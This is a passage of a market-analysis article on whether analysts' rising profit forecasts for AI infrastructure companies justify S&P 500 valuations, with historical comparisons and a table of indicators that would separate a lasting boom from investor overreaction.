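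Goldman's forecast of a 16% return on the S&P 500 over twelve months depends on a higher price-to-earnings ratio as well as higher profits. Its target of 8,700 would be about 19 times its own forward earnings forecast in November 2027, compared with 17.6 in early December 2026. The ratio would stay near 18 only if analysts' higher earnings forecasts proved right. Oppenheimer's team expects falling bond yields to support valuations, with the Federal Reserve moving towards rate cuts late in 2027. On 4 December, however, traders saw a 95% chance of a rate rise within days and expected two more in 2027. Oppenheimer's forecast for shares could therefore be wrong even if he is right about AI profits.

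### What rising forecasts can prove

Optimists are right that, as of December 2026, no earnings bubble has burst, because analysts are still raising their profit forecasts. But this is a weak reason to expect profits to last, partly because forward forecasts, which cover the next 12 months, can rise even when analysts change nothing. Suppose analysts expected profits of 100 in 2026 and 115 in 2027. The forward forecast would be 100 in early January and 112.5 in early November. On that assumption, the passing of ten months accounts for more than a third of this year's 34% rise in the forward forecast. Forecasts for a fixed year avoid this problem. Goldman's own forecast for 2027 has risen by 21% since April, so the upgrades are real but smaller than they appear.

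The upgrades have also gone disproportionately to the companies whose profits are in doubt. *S&P 500 Other Than AI Infrastructure Is Growing at 0%* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Lance Roberts, chief investment strategist at RIA Advisors, said in May that forward growth in S&P 500 earnings fell to zero without AI infrastructure and energy. The headline goes too far, because Roberts was describing how much analysts had changed their forecasts for 2027 since January, and an unchanged forecast can still be a forecast of growth. The median company's profit had just risen 14%. But if the upgrades were mainly for AI suppliers, they aren't independent evidence that those suppliers' profits will last.

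Share prices can also peak months before business weakens, which is the delay that Berezin warned about. Cisco's shares peaked in March 2000, but its sales dropped sharply only in early 2001. Micron's shares peaked in May 2018, three months before the end of its most profitable year. Both companies' business was still excellent two months after the peak, about as much time as has passed since October 2026. To use invented percentages, suppose analysts would still be raising forecasts at this stage in 80% of cases where profits later collapse, and in 95% of cases where they don't. Someone who started with even odds should then put the chance that profits will last at 95 / (95 + 80), or 54%. Rising forecasts would have to be much rarer before a collapse to be strong evidence that profits will last.

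For a similar reason, falling share prices are an unreliable guide to future profits. Investors who sell shares in AI suppliers could be repeating the mistake of Apple shareholders who sold in 2012 because they feared a collapse in profits that never came.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The following would be more informative than suppliers' profits in early 2027, which will hardly help because they will come mostly from orders that customers have already placed.

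| What to watch | If the profits won't last | If investors have overreacted |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' 2028 forecasts for AI infrastructure companies | They fall, after share prices | They hold steady or rise |
| Memory prices and rents for older AI chips | They fall as new factories and chips arrive | They stay high even as supply grows |
| Hyperscalers' spending plans for 2028 | Flat or lower | Higher, and paid for mainly from their own cash |
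| Growth in cloud revenue | It drops well below 40% a year | It stays near the present 55% |
| Labs' revenue | Several labs stall at once | One lab's losses are another's gains |

Chip and memory prices are probably the first of these to move, because they respond within weeks, while companies publish spending plans only every few months. But a fall in memory prices alone could mean either that customers want less memory or that factories have caught up with demand. If the hyperscalers kept buying more memory while prices fell, demand for AI would be sound, but the memory makers' profits would still have been too high to last.

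Share prices could provide a further clue when a hyperscaler next announces lower capex than analysts expect. When Microsoft did so in July, its shares rose, and chip shares rose the same day. If investors now bid up the hyperscaler's shares and sell those of its suppliers, they have come to see the suppliers' profits as a cost that hyperscalers can cut.
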